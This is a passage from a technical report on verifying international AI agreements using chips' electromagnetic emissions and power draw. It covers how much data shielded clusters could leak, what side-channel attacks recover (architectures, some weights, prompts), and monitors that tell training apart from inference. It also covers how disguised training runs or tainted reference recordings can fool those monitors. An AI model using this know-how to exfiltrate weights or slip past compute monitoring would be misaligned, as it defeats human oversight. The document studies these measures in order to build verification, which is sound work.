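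Emissions from many chips add in step only if the chips' timing agrees to within a small fraction of a cycle. This is easy for a pattern that repeats every second or so. It is harder at 1 GHz, because a cycle lasts a billionth of a second, the clocks of separate servers drift, and waves from racks a few metres apart reach the receiver at different points in their cycles. The combined signal can therefore preserve the slow rhythm of the whole hall, but it blurs the fast detail that might reveal what each chip is calculating.

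A verifier might be able to tell that a large share of the hall's chips are working in step, which is a reason to suspect training. But other computing jobs can also keep thousands of chips in step, and training by reinforcement learning includes long stretches when the chips are not in step. The verifier would have far less chance of learning which model the chips were training or whether the operator had registered the run.

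In an idealised cluster of 10,000 chips, 100 chips working in step produce about the same amplitude as the other 9,900 working at random, and a smaller group would produce less. Real chips are neither identical nor fully independent, so the number needed to match the rest at an actual site could be well above or below 100.

### How much data a leak can carry

The Shannon-Hartley theorem gives the highest rate at which data can pass reliably through a noisy channel:

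*C* = *B* log₂(1 + *S*/*N*).

*C* is the channel capacity in bits per second. *B* is the bandwidth, the width in hertz of the range of frequencies the signal can use. *S* is the signal power at the receiver, and *N* (which earlier stood for a number of chips) is the noise power in the same band. The base-2 logarithm converts the number of levels a receiver can tell apart into bits. *C* is an upper limit that practical equipment does not reach.

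Suppose a channel is 1 MHz wide and the signal is 1,000 times as strong as the noise. The capacity is then about 10 million bits per second. Shielding that removes 30 dB, or 99.9% of the signal power, makes signal and noise equal but cuts the capacity only tenfold, to 1 million bits per second. Another 30 dB cuts it to about 1,400 bits per second. Once the signal is well below the noise, every further 10 dB cuts the capacity by a factor of ten. The first layers of shielding therefore reduce capacity by a much smaller factor than later layers that remove the same number of decibels.

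A channel's capacity stays above zero as long as any signal remains. MIRI calculates that a signal 62 dB weaker than the noise, or more than a million times weaker, could in principle still carry up to 1,000 bits per second over a band 1 GHz wide. Physical measurements can therefore support a claim that any leak is slower than a certain rate, but they cannot certify that there is no leak.

For weights, a bound on the rate may be enough. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, contains

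70 × 10⁹ × 8 = 5.6 × 10¹¹ bits.

Transmitting 70 gigabytes of data would take about 3.5 years at 5 kilobits per second. It would take about 65 days at 100 kilobits per second, a rate that one laboratory experiment achieved by radio through a concrete wall. The table gives the same calculation for other contents and rates, assuming a continuous leak without errors.

| What leaks | Size in bits | At 100 bits per second | At 5 kilobits per second | At 100 kilobits per second |
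|---|---|---|---|---|
| An encryption key | 256 | 2.6 seconds | 0.05 seconds | 0.003 seconds |
| A page of text (3,000 characters) | 24,000 | 4 minutes | 5 seconds | 0.2 seconds |
| 70 billion parameters at half a byte each | 2.8 × 10¹¹ | 89 years | 1.8 years | 32 days |
| 70 billion parameters at one byte each | 5.6 × 10¹¹ | 177 years | 3.5 years | 65 days |
| 1 trillion parameters at one byte each | 8 × 10¹² | 2,500 years | 51 years | 2.5 years |

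A leak far too slow to transmit model weights can still transmit a key or a written message almost at once. A verifier who wants to protect only the weights can tolerate such a leak, but an operator with passwords or research secrets on the same machines may not be able to.

The time needed to transmit a model's weights depends heavily on the model. Storing each parameter in half a byte instead of a whole one halves the time, usually with some loss of quality, and a smaller model takes less time than a larger one. A limit that looks safe for today's largest model may not protect a compressed or smaller model that people later come to value. However, weights that take three years to transmit may be obsolete by the time they arrive.

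MIRI's proposal relies on this arithmetic. It would limit hidden leakage to a few kilobits per second rather than eliminate it, which makes the defences much cheaper. MIRI argues that at such rates a cluster could not take part in distributed training that shares updates at every step, and could barely serve a hidden model jointly with another site.

The limit has to cover all channels together, however, because their capacities add up. A filter on a power line has to let the mains current through, and commercial TEMPEST filters typically also pass signals up to the kilohertz range. MIRI estimates that this leftover band could carry between 10 and 67 kilobits per second on each cable. A group of eight racks has 64 such cables, for a total of up to 4.3 megabits per second, which is enough to send out the weights of the 70-billion-parameter model in a day and a half. This rate is a theoretical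 maximum, and MIRI proposes further measures to reduce it. But those measures would have to bring it down to a few kilobits per second, and nobody has yet built a full prototype of the design and tested it against attacks.

Channel capacity also limits what a verifier can learn, though the verifier needs much less information. Whether a large training run took place this month is a single bit, which even a very poor channel could in principle supply. However, the emissions may not contain that bit, even if the channel's capacity is high. A covert transmitter can choose a signal that suits its receiver, whereas a verifier has to rely on whatever the machines happen to emit, and the site's operator may be altering those emissions.

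### The conflict between shielding and monitoring

Shielding helps an operator keep its model weights from leaking, but it also removes the signal that an outside verifier would use to look for unregistered training. A 100 dB shield cuts a radio signal's power ten-billionfold, the same loss as moving the receiver 100,000 times farther away. An antenna 30 metres from a shielded source would therefore do no better than one 3,000 kilometres from an unshielded source. According to NAVFAC's handbook, TEMPEST shielding is meant to make emissions "undetectable" in uncontrolled areas outside, so even an honest operator who achieved this would leave the verifier with nothing to measure.

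Kuhn suggests how the 100 dB figure was derived. He estimates that 60 dB should protect ordinary office equipment from an eavesdropper 30 metres away at a quiet site, and that protection against an antenna 30 cm outside the wall takes another 40 dB. The full figure therefore already allows for a listener much closer than the fence. A cluster uses up part of that margin because it emits more than an office computer, and 10,000 devices together may emit 40 dB more than one. Most of that extra power is the overlapping emissions of many chips, apart from any shared rhythm that gets through.

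The parties could agree to leave the shielding off, but anyone in range could then receive the signal, including other states and the thieves the operator wanted protection from. The operator would be giving up security to make a rival's monitoring easier, which is harder to justify the more valuable the weights are.

A more promising reply is that real shields leak. In its handbook, NAVFAC calls doors the weakest link in the system. In tests it cites, some types of door seal lost as much as 15 dB of attenuation in four months of routine use. Rooms made of bolted panels lost 15 to 20 dB in three years even under ideal laboratory conditions, and NAVFAC considers a loss of 40 dB within a year quite possible in harsher surroundings. In early measurements, power filters in working installations provided 20 to 30 dB less attenuation than specified.

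Cooling needs large openings, but builders can limit the radio signals that escape through them by filling the air ducts with a metal honeycomb, which still lets air through. Each cell is a metal tube, which blocks radio waves that are too long for its width, and the loss grows with the tube's length. By NAVFAC's formula, cells a quarter of an inch wide and an inch deep weaken signals by well over 100 dB, even at 10 GHz. A metal pipe or wire that passes through the wall can still conduct the signal out unless the builders bond it to the shield or fit a filter. NAVFAC's *High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (HEMP) Shielding* (2026), the current American guide specification for rooms hardened against a nuclear pulse, calls for welded steel, filters on every electrical line, and treated openings for pipes, air and even optical fibre.

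AI racks are harder to shield because they need powerful airflow, heavy power cables and many fibre links. MIRI doubts that enclosures around them could easily match the 100 dB of attenuation that some existing shielded rooms achieve. *ShieldBypass* (Awal and Rahman, 2026) detected some leakage despite shielding, in a laboratory study of small circuit boards with a probe close to the shield.

These faults do not make outside monitoring workable. A room that has lost 40 of its 100 dB of shielding still reduces signal power by a factor of a million. The verifier would not know in advance where a leak was or how large, so it could not estimate its chance of detecting a violation, and the leak might disappear the next time somebody cleaned the door seals. A spy could also use any leak that helped the verifier, so an honest operator would have a good reason to close it, and a dishonest operator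 could give the same reason while closing it to avoid detection.

The lack of a detectable signal outside such a hall therefore shows good shielding rather than an absence of training. It is slightly better evidence that weights are not escaping, provided the verifier has been able to test the shield. An inspector can do this by placing a transmitter of known strength inside, measuring how much of its signal gets out, and calculating an upper limit on how much data could escape by radio. The inspector needs access to the hall for this test and must repeat it because seals and seams deteriorate.

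The remaining option is to put the sensor inside the shield, as close to the chips as the operator permits. Two recent studies, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) and *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), already used electrical measurements taken at this range from an Nvidia H200 GPU. The steep fading of near fields no longer matters there, and the shield helps by blocking outside interference. MIRI goes further and has the verifier supply the enclosure as well as the sensors.

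The main obstacle is then gaining the operator's trust, and the instrument's findings still have to leave the shielded room. A yes-or-no answer takes only one bit, so the outgoing line can be extremely slow. At one bit per second, sending the 70-billion-parameter model would take nearly 18,000 years, but sending a stolen 256-bit key would take a little over four minutes, so the operator would still want to control exactly what the line carries.

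## Laboratory experiments that read neural networks from GPU emissions

Several research groups have recovered details of neural networks from the emissions of graphics cards, at first with a sensor beside the power cable and later from across a room. Most of them were studying whether a competitor could steal a secret design without breaking into the computer that ran it. Their experiments also give a verifier some measured examples of what a receiver can learn from a working AI chip.

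A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which performs one kind of calculation and passes the result to the next. The network's architecture is the ordered list of layers and their settings, such as the size and number of the filters that an image-recognition layer slides across a picture. Training then sets the weights. Someone who learns only the architecture knows what network to build but still has to train it.

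### A sensor at the power cable

Maia, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, placed a $3 magnetic sensor within a few millimetres of a graphics card's power cable. Some operations draw more current than others, so the magnetic field around the cable changes with the operation. The card waits for all its cores to finish one step of the calculation before starting the next, and the signal drops sharply during the wait. These drops mark where each step begins and ends, and the shape of the signal between them depends on the kind of step.

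The researchers recorded a GPU's emissions while it ran 500 known networks, then used the recordings to train a program that labels each moment of the signal with the step under way. On an Nvidia Titan V, the program correctly labelled 96.8% of moments in a separate test set. It recovered the exact sequence of steps for 40 of the 64 test networks, the longest of which had 514 steps. The team then rebuilt seven well-known image-recognition networks from their signals and trained the copies on the same data as the originals, and the copies were about as accurate.

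Such percentages can overstate how well a method works. Convolutions, the filtering steps in image recognition, take much longer than most other steps and accounted for three-quarters of the moments in the Titan V test, so a program that always answered "convolution" would have scored about 75%. Most of the tested program's errors fell on brief, uncommon steps. When it reported a step called average pooling, for example, it was right only 37% of the time.

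The signal depended on the kind of operation and the amount of data, not on the particular values, so the sensor revealed architectures but not weights. That would reassure an operator but limit a verifier. If an operator registered one run and then secretly trained the same architecture on different data, the two runs would probably look alike.

Accuracy also depended on having recordings from similar hardware. The team trained the program on five cards and tested it on a sixth, repeating this for each of the six. Accuracy ranged from 61.3% for the oldest card to 93.9% for one closely related to some of the other five. Light background use of the same card made little difference, but accuracy fell below 50% once a second job was using roughly half of the card's capacity.

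### Why memory activity shapes the emission

The magnetic field around a power cable fades too fast to be useful across a room, but some of the radio waves from a graphics card contain similar information. These waves come largely from the card's memory.

A graphics card has its own memory chips, kept in step by a clock signal that switches billions of times a second and gives off a fairly steady radio tone. When the processor reads from memory or writes to it, the currents in the surrounding circuits change, and the tone becomes stronger or weaker. This unintended effect of the wiring works like AM radio, in which a station varies the strength of a steady tone to carry speech.

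Running a neural network moves a lot of data in and out of memory. For each layer, the processor fetches the weights and the input, does the arithmetic and writes back the result. A convolution moves data in a different pattern from a layer that connects every input to every output, and a larger layer takes longer. The strength of the tone therefore follows the sequence of layers.

Manufacturers vary the clock's frequency slightly to spread its energy over a wider range, which helps the card meet interference limits. This doesn't remove the energy or the pattern in it.

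In *CLAIRVOYANCE* (2022), Liang, Zhan and colleagues used the memory tone to study an Nvidia RTX 2080 from 2 metres away, first in the open and then through a drywall partition 16 cm thick. They identified the main layers of two common image-recognition networks, largely by eye, and the time each layer took helped them estimate its settings. Some of the shortest layers were hard to tell apart, and small images did not produce a clear enough signal. The method could not recover weights. Liang and colleagues called the work preliminary, and it covered few networks, but it showed that a receiver did not have to touch the machine.

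### ModelSpy

Xiao, Feng and colleagues (2026) built ModelSpy, a system that reads these radio signals automatically, and described it in *Peering Inside the Black-Box*. The paper won a Distinguished Paper Award at NDSS, a leading computer security conference, according to AlphaGalileo's *AI Blueprints Stolen with a Single Antenna... Countermeasures Also Proposed*. The team tested five Nvidia consumer cards, the RTX 3060, 3060 Ti and 3070 and the newer-generation RTX 4060 and 4060 Ti. They created 2,820 network architectures, with 2 to 152 layers, and collected data from 141,000 inference trials.

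Of those trials, 26,000 supplied radio recordings. For the other 115,000, the team used logs of memory activity from monitoring software on the computer itself. Because memory traffic shapes the emission, the log and the radio signal rise and fall together. The program could learn most of what it needed from the logs, which are easy to collect and label, and then adjust to real emissions with far fewer recordings. Adding the logs raised its accuracy on layers from 92.5% to 97.6%.

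A cooperative operator could give a verifier similar logs from its own chips, which would spare both sides a long series of radio measurements. The verifier would then need a way to check that the logs were genuine, and the operator would have to choose sample jobs that revealed nothing valuable.

The main test used 13,000 of the radio recordings, from 260 architectures that the program had not seen during training. Each recording lasted about an eighth of a second on average, and the receiver normally stood one metre from the computer. The program labelled 97.6% of moments with the correct layer type and estimated 94.0% of the layer settings correctly.

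The complete list of layers was less accurate than one would expect from the first figure. Correcting the program's list would take about one insertion, deletion or change for every seven layers. For ResNet-101, a deep image-recognition network with many branching connections, it would take one for every five. When the team applied the method of Maia and colleagues to the same radio recordings, the resulting list needed about one correction for every two layers. Much of the improvement therefore came from better analysis of a weak signal, and later methods may do better.

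#### Distance, walls and interference

The team tested the effect of distance with one card, the RTX 3060 Ti, and 100 unfamiliar architectures. Accuracy in identifying layers was above 86.7% at five metres but fell to 42.3% at seven. Accuracy in identifying settings fell from 88.4% right beside the computer to 81.7% at five metres. The researchers put the working range at six metres, though a preliminary test with a larger antenna succeeded from more than ten metres.

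ModelSpy's performance drops steeply between five and seven metres. A radio wave that spreads freely loses only about half its power (3 dB) over that distance, so ModelSpy seems to work well until the signal falls to a certain level and then to fail quickly. At 50 metres, the signal would have a hundredth of the power it had at five, even without a wall in the way.

The researchers also varied other conditions, again with the RTX 3060 Ti. The table includes a test with a busy WiFi access point near the computer and a change between PyTorch and TensorFlow, two software libraries for building and running neural networks.

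| Condition | Moments labelled with the correct layer | Settings estimated correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No wall or added interference | 97.1% | 88.4% |
| Wooden wall | 96.0% | 87.7% |
| Glass wall | 96.3% | 87.3% |
| Concrete wall | 96.1% | 85.7% |
| WiFi access point 2 metres from the computer | 96.6% | 85.5% |
| WiFi access point 1 metre from the computer | 88.4% | 80.7% |
| Program trained on PyTorch, network running on TensorFlow | 66.9% | 65.3% |
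| Program trained on both libraries, network running on TensorFlow | 95.0% | 91.5% |

Walls made little difference in the team's tests, which suggests that the receiver was getting more signal than it needed. But the team reported distance and walls as separate experiments, so the results do not show that the receiver could read a network from five metres away through concrete. Kuhn gives a loss of 7 dB for a concrete-block wall, which is more than twice the loss between five and seven metres. A wall that hardly matters at close range could therefore prevent the same receiver from reading the network a few metres farther back.

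A single WiFi access point handling a large download a metre away reduced accuracy on layers by nearly nine percentage points. The effect almost disappeared at two metres, so interference on this scale is manageable in an office. It could be a bigger problem in a data hall, which has far more equipment, much of it emitting the same kind of signal that the receiver must isolate.

#### Unfamiliar hardware

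Changing the software library reduced accuracy more than any wall did. The two libraries compute the same layer in different ways, so a program trained on one library's emission patterns misreads the other's. Training on examples from both solved the problem, but only because the team knew which libraries to include.

The same difficulty arises with hardware. ModelSpy averaged between 85% and 92% accuracy on layers when trained on one card and tested on another of the same generation. Across generations, the average fell to 70.5%, with 60.3% for the worst pairing. Because this measure gives more weight to layers that run longer, a score of 70% may mean that ModelSpy identified little beyond the longest-running layers.

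A verifier could avoid much of this loss by buying the same model of chip and practising on it. That may be possible with an Nvidia chip, but would be harder with one that a state designs for its own use and doesn't export.

ModelSpy also performs poorly on layer types and settings missing from its training data. The researchers expect to reduce this weakness by adding more examples. But AI developers keep inventing new designs, and a secret project is more likely than most to use one that outsiders have not seen.

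### Weights and private text

The values a chip multiplies also affect its emissions, but much less than the type of operation does. To detect the effect, researchers have had to compare a very large number of recordings, usually made with a probe almost touching the chip.

*BarraCUDA* (2023) described an attack that recovered weights from the graphics processors on two small Nvidia boards, the Jetson Nano and Jetson Orin Nano. The attack targeted the processors' general-purpose cores. *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to tensor cores, the circuits that perform most of the matrix multiplication in modern AI. This brings the experiments closer to the hardware used for large models, but the target was again a Jetson Orin Nano, whose silicon is exposed and easy to reach.

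With a probe directly over the chip, Horvath and colleagues recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer network. About 100,000 recordings were usually enough to recover a weight, whereas *BarraCUDA* had needed millions. The researchers made the task easier by choosing the network's inputs. They point out that choosing inputs this way will not work against a language model, which converts each word into a fixed set of numbers before the main calculation begins.

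They also ran an exploratory study at longer range on a desktop RTX 4090 running Llama 3.2 1B, a language model with about a billion weights. The radio signal clearly showed how many tokens (words or pieces of words) the model had produced. It also showed that larger batches of prompts took longer to process. In statistical tests, both the inputs and the weights detectably affected the signal.

In one test, the researchers recorded the chip's emissions from 100 cm away, through glass. They assumed that an attacker already knew seven weights in a group of eight and had to find the last one from 5,106 possible values. They tested three groups, using two million recordings. The correct value ranked first for one group, fifth for another and twelfth for the third.

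Picking one value out of 5,106 takes about 12 bits of information. Two million recordings therefore supplied at best about 12 bits for each targeted weight, and the researchers had simplified the problem by assuming the values of the other seven. The same recordings might help with other weights too, but recovering a billion weights this way would still be extremely slow. Horvath and colleagues say that exploiting the long-range leak is "not yet practical" and that metal shielding would stop it.

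These results are fairly reassuring for a verifier checking that no weights are leaving a cluster. Accidental emissions look like a very poor way to steal a large model, and a verifier should worry more about someone copying the file or transmitting it on purpose. The risk is greater when developers adapt a public model by training a small set of extra weights, as they often do, because a thief needs only those weights. Even then, the published recoveries of more than a few weights needed a probe at the chip.

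Emissions can also reveal what people ask a model and what it answers. In *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026) ran the same billion-weight Llama model on a Raspberry Pi 5, a credit-card-sized computer, with a probe against the circuit board beneath the processor. Their program identified which of 50 sensitive words, such as "cancer" and "HIV", the model was producing, with 97.2% accuracy. For words missing from the program's training data, its top 100 guesses from a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens included the correct one in 67% of cases. The researchers could also reconstruct the general meaning of some prompts.

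The laboratory set-up made the sensitive word considerably easier to recover. The model gave two-token replies in which that word always came second, and the computer signalled when the relevant calculation began. The processor was an ordinary CPU running one request at a time, whereas a data-centre GPU usually handles many people's prompts together. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that anyone could read prompts from a large cluster, but it does show that emissions can reveal users' private information as well as the operator's.

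### From one graphics card to a training cluster

A verifier could not assume that ModelSpy would work at the fence of an AI site. Xiao and colleagues tested one consumer card at a time, whereas a training cluster contains thousands of data-centre chips. These chips usually carry their memory in stacks beside the processor, inside the same package, instead of in separate chips on the circuit board, so the memory emission may be weaker or have a different pattern. A server's metal case and rack also obstruct the emission further. Only measurements on data-centre servers could show how much these differences matter.

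*Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2026), a survey of side-channel research, warns that new kinds of AI chip reach the market before anyone fully understands how they leak information. It also lists ordinary features of AI work that make emissions harder to read, including inputs of varying size, mixed-precision arithmetic, and automatic reordering of a chip's jobs. A verifier would face all of these at once, and results from one generation of hardware could soon be out of date.

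#### Many chips at once

Xiao and colleagues leave systems with more than one GPU to future work. Large models often run on several chips that each handle different layers, so the receiver would pick up several parts of the network at once. The researchers suggest using several antennas to separate the signals. That might work for a computer with two or four cards, but it is much less promising in a hall where thousands of other chips drown out each one and neighbouring chips may be only centimetres apart.

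The power-cable experiment avoided this problem by putting the sensor next to the source. Maia and colleagues could isolate one card in a multi-GPU workstation as long as its power cable was more than 7 mm from the others. A verifier who wants to read individual chips therefore has a strong reason to ask for sensors inside the racks. With sensors farther away, the verifier would have to rely on the chips' combined signal.

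A verifier might still be able to use the slow rhythm that chips share when they train one model. ModelSpy had to find the boundaries between layers that may last only thousandths of a second, and a verifier might not need such fine detail. None of these experiments measured the combined rhythm of a large cluster, so they provide little evidence either way.

#### Training instead of inference

All of these studies recorded emissions during inference. Maia and colleagues assumed that their target network was not being trained and said their method could not detect operations that occur only during training. They thought it might extend to a network in training if the analysis used only the forward pass.

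A verifier would instead want to look for the backward calculations and weight updates, because these distinguish training from inference. There is no obvious physical reason why they should be harder to detect than a forward pass, since they also involve large multiplications and heavy memory traffic. But the published accuracies do not measure detection of these steps, so a verifier cannot use a figure for recognising convolutions to estimate how well it would recognise training.

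In some respects the verifier has the easier task, because it doesn't need to know the size of every filter. Errors that would ruin a detailed reconstruction might not matter if the broad pattern is clear. A large training run also lasts for weeks, whereas ModelSpy had to reconstruct a network from a recording that lasted a fraction of a second.

Unlike an eavesdropper, the verifier also has to determine whether the run is large enough to count and whether the operator has registered it. To do this, it would need to compare the signal with reliable records from the operator.

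False alarms would also accumulate. A program that checked a cluster once an hour and wrongly reported training in 1% of checks would raise about seven false alarms in a 30-day month (720 checks). The verifier could remove most random errors by acting only on signals that persist for several days, but this would not prevent false alarms from a legitimate job that consistently resembles training.

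Another difference is that the target computers in these experiments behaved normally, except in tests where the researchers added interference or extra work to see how well it hid the signal. An operator hiding a forbidden run would have months to prepare, so 97.6% is not an estimate of *d*, the probability of detecting a violation. The true value could be far lower, and no experiment of this kind has measured it.

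### What the operator would expose

The success of these experiments is a problem for the operator, because it shows that emissions can reveal a network's design. Xiao and colleagues rebuilt four image-recognition networks from their emissions, and after training on the same data, the copies came within one percentage point of the originals' accuracy. A competitor with the same information about a leading language model would still need the data and computing power to train it, but could skip some of the expensive experiments that led to the design.

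Knowing a model's architecture also helps an attacker fool it. The ModelSpy team made small changes to pictures so that an image-recognition network would misidentify them. They prepared the changes on a substitute network and then tried them on the target. The success rate was about 20 percentage points higher with a substitute built from the target's emissions than with a mixture of standard networks. The networks were small and the attack was simple, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a large language model.

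How much an operator would lose from emission monitoring depends on what is already public. A company that releases its model's weights also reveals the architecture, so a competitor would learn little new about the design from the emissions, though it might learn how heavily the company uses the model. The architecture of a closed model, or of an experimental one still in training, may be among the things the operator most wants to keep secret, and an agreement would also be most likely to cover runs of these models.

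A promise from the verifier would not fully solve this problem, because anyone with a detailed recording can analyse it again with better methods, as the ModelSpy team did when they compared two programs on the same signals. The operator would have to trust the other government with every recording it kept, for as long as the information remained valuable. One way round this is an information barrier, a device that analyses the signal itself and shows the inspector only an agreed answer.

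A signal that left the building would also reach people not bound by any agreement. Placing the verifier's sensor inside a shielded hall would keep outsiders from receiving the signal, but it would give the verifier the clear, close-range view from which researchers have recovered the most information.

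## Tests of telling training apart from other work

Some years before the current interest in AI agreements, security engineers were using stray emissions to check what software a device was running. They compared the device's emissions with a recording of its normal behaviour. More recent studies have tried to recognise AI training directly, using a sensor on a graphics card's power cable or readings from the card itself.

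### Comparing a device with a trusted recording

In September 2015 the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) invited proposals for a programme called Leveraging the Analog Domain for Security, or LADS, as Defense One's *Pentagon takes an analog approach to securing the Internet of Things* (2015) reported. The programme, which had a budget of $36 million according to OODA Loop's *Cybersecurity* (2016), concentrated on small computers built into other equipment. A separate monitor would measure a device's radio emissions, sound, heat and power use to confirm which software it was running, according to DARPA's *Leveraging the Analog Domain for Security*. Monitoring software on the device itself would be less reliable, because an intruder who took over the device could take over the monitor too.

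*CASPER*, a LADS project described in *CASPER Security Monitoring Using Unintended RF Emissions*, monitored a device through its radio emissions, without access to its source code. CASPER sorted the emissions into groups, each corresponding to a state of the program, and learned how those states normally followed one another. It raised an alert when the device departed from that pattern.

A monitor of this kind needs a reference recording made while the device was running only approved code, because it can classify a waveform only by comparison. If an intruder was already in the device when engineers made the recording, the monitor will treat the intruder's code as normal. Engineers also need a new recording whenever an approved software update changes the emissions. This is manageable for a thermostat that runs the same program for years, but harder for a research cluster that may run new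 code every day.

Angelos Keromytis, who had managed LADS, later helped apply the idea to neural networks on graphics cards. In *Resilience Analysis of Electromagnetic Side-channels against Weight Perturbations*, a paper for the 2024 MILCOM conference on military communications, Yilmaz and Keromytis tried to detect tampering with a network's weights. They placed a probe against the back of two small Nvidia cards, where no heatsink was in the way. The cards ran a network that decided whether a picture contained a military aircraft. The researchers recorded the unaltered network's emissions as a "golden sample" and measured how far later recordings differed from it.

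Some of the tampering was hard to notice from the network's answers. Setting 20% of the nodes in a layer to zero reduced accuracy by only about two percentage points at worst, but changed the emissions during that layer's part of the calculation. The method could not reliably detect smaller changes of this kind to the image-filtering layers. Adding random noise to the weights affected the signal more widely.

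A verifier can check a finished model against a golden sample because the model's weights should stay the same. Training changes the weights at every step, so the verifier has no fixed copy to compare against and must recognise training from the pattern of work. Yilmaz and Keromytis did not test whether a verifier can do this.

### A current probe on one GPU

The most direct test so far is in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, by Simone Gargiulo and Gabriel Kulp. They clamped a Rogowski coil, a flexible loop that responds to changes in current, around the wires of the auxiliary power cable feeding one Nvidia H200 NVL, a data-centre card. A digitiser sampled the coil's output about 10 million times a second. Because the sensor was in contact with the cable, the experiment did not directly test reception across a room.

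Gargiulo and Kulp recorded 17 openly available language models with between 4 billion and 21 billion weights. Each model ran inference and three kinds of training. The first adjusted all the weights, the second adjusted only a small set of added weights, and the third combined several batches of examples before each adjustment. They made ten five-second recordings of each model running each of these four workloads, for a total of 680. Another 250 recordings covered 25 states and tasks unrelated to AI, such as sitting idle and sorting numbers.

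Their program decided whether a recording showed AI work and, if so, whether the work was training or inference. It used 30 measurements of each recording, most of them describing how the signal's energy was spread across frequencies. It made both decisions with a random forest, which takes the most common answer from many decision trees. To see whether the program worked on unfamiliar models, the researchers tested it on models whose recordings it had not learned from.

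It put 97% of recordings in the correct class. Training made up 55% of the collection, so a program that always answered "training" would have scored 55%. The researchers also report an F1 score, which for each class combines precision *P* (the share of the program's answers for that class that are correct) with recall *R* (the share of the class that it finds):

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

The score was 0.955 out of 1 with the three classes weighted equally, so the result did not come only from doing well on the largest class.

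Training seems to be identifiable by the weight update at the end of each step, which inference doesn't have. The forward and backward passes are heavy on arithmetic, but the update mostly moves numbers in and out of memory, so the card briefly draws less current and the signal shifts towards lower frequencies.

Nearly all the signal's energy lay below 20 kHz, and the stages of training differed most clearly below 200 Hz. The program was still 95% accurate when the researchers kept only one reading in 256. A cheap sensor at the cable may therefore be enough. A receiver at the fence is less promising, because magnetic fields at these frequencies fade very steeply with distance. The low-frequency pattern might still travel further as a variation in a higher-frequency radio tone, which is how ModelSpy read networks from across a room.

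#### Disguised training

Gargiulo and Kulp also made 680 recordings of training that they had disguised in four ways. The disguises made training 28% to 69% slower in the four models for which they report the slowdown.

A program trained only on undisguised work caught every recording of one disguise but was much less reliable on the others. For the hardest disguise, the estimated detection rate was between 30% and 74%, a wide range because success varied from model to model.

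The researchers then trained the program on three disguises at a time and tested it on the fourth. It caught at least 99% of the recordings for three of the four disguises, but only 48% to 88% for the hardest. Adding a rule that searched for the brief dip during a weight update raised that to at least 98%. They had set the rule to cause no extra false alarms on their own undisguised recordings, but it caused a few when they set it on some of those recordings and tested it on others.

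#### How far the result carries over

Gargiulo and Kulp stress that they tested only one card and a small set of disguises. Each recording also captured only one continuously running job, and every training recording included at least one complete weight update. A verifier watching a real cluster would see jobs start, stop and overlap.

The inference recordings covered only prompt processing. A working chatbot also generates its answer one token at a time. Memory speed is the main limit on this stage, as it is on the weight update in training. The 97% figure therefore doesn't cover token generation, which is a large part of ordinary inference and might be easy to confuse with training.

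A later experiment, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* by Tom Kimpson, applied two of Gargiulo and Kulp's published programs to new recordings from an H200 NVL. The version trained only on undisguised work mislabelled 2.4% of prompt processing as training, but it missed one hidden training run completely. The version trained on disguises caught that run but also mislabelled all of the prompt processing as training. Kimpson's equipment recorded at a lower rate and without the same filtering, which may account for part of the difference. Even so, a verifier relying on either program's published accuracy would have been badly misled.

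### Comparing a GPU with its declared work

Kimpson's own method again uses a known-good reference. The operator declares what a card will do, and the verifier records the card's emissions while it does that work. Software learns the pattern of the declared work from these recordings and flags anything else, so it needs no examples of forbidden training. To go unnoticed, a hidden job would have to look like the declared work, which is harder than looking unlike training.

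Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current while one small language model with 168 million weights ran on the card. The declared work was idling, processing prompts and generating text. The method flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways.

He then ran the method as a continuous monitor, which raised an alarm only when three of five successive windows looked wrong. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden within declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds. In 8.8 hours of declared work it raised one false alarm, but the card was idle for nearly all of that time and generated text for less than half an hour. The monitor raised no false alarms while the card was generating text, but that period was too short to rule out a rate of about six false alarms an hour.

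The reference recordings can fail in two ways. If they leave out a kind of declared work, the monitor may raise an alarm whenever the card does that work, and the verifier will soon notice the problem. If they contain training, the monitor can learn to accept training. It then raises no alarm when training occurs, so it looks like a working monitor that has detected none. Kimpson concludes that verifiers have to witness the recording and should later test the monitor by running known training that closely resembles the declared work.

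The verifier also has to keep the reference up to date. In a rough check, Kimpson's references from a few minutes of text generation on one day flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days. References covering several days were much more stable. An operator that serves many models to a changing mix of users would have far more to declare and record, and the study does not measure how the effort grows.

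An alarm from this monitor means that the card did undeclared work, which may not be training. When Kimpson ran undeclared work unrelated to AI, the alarm was on almost the whole time. Those alarms are correct under a rule requiring the operator to declare all work, but they would be false alarms under a rule that covered only large training runs.

### Readings from the chips themselves

A data-centre GPU already measures its own power draw, temperature, memory use and activity. Such readings do not reveal a model's weights or training data. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine of them, taken once a second. They collected 1,404 runs on nine Nvidia GPU models, ranging from a laptop chip to the B200 data-centre card. There were 867 training runs, 352 inference runs and 185 runs of other work, such as scientific simulation and cryptocurrency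 mining. They had disguised 421 of the training runs.

The program classified 30-second stretches of readings from runs it had not learned from. It was right 98.2% of the time, identifying 98.9% of training stretches and mislabelling 3.06% of other stretches as training. Accuracy was almost the same with five-second stretches.

The program needed training data from varied hardware. When trained on eight of the nine GPU models, it classified undisguised work on the ninth with more than 99% accuracy, whichever model the researchers left out. Programs trained on a single consumer card often scored below 50% on data-centre cards. A verifier might therefore be able to classify work on a new Nvidia chip, but the study did not cover chips from other makers.

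In a separate test on one card, Rahman and Tajdari compared how much arithmetic different jobs did for each byte they fetched from memory. Of 286 set-ups that were not training, 101 fell within the range typical of training. Their program had to rely on how the readings changed over time, because a simple measure like this one would not have separated the jobs as well.

#### Five rounds of disguise and detection

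Over five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari invented new disguises and then retrained the program to detect them. After training on examples of a disguise, the program caught every further run of that kind. Disguises it had not been trained on were harder to detect, and an operator determined to cheat would presumably invent one. The researchers therefore held back each of 20 families of disguise in turn, trained the program on the rest and tested it on the one held back.

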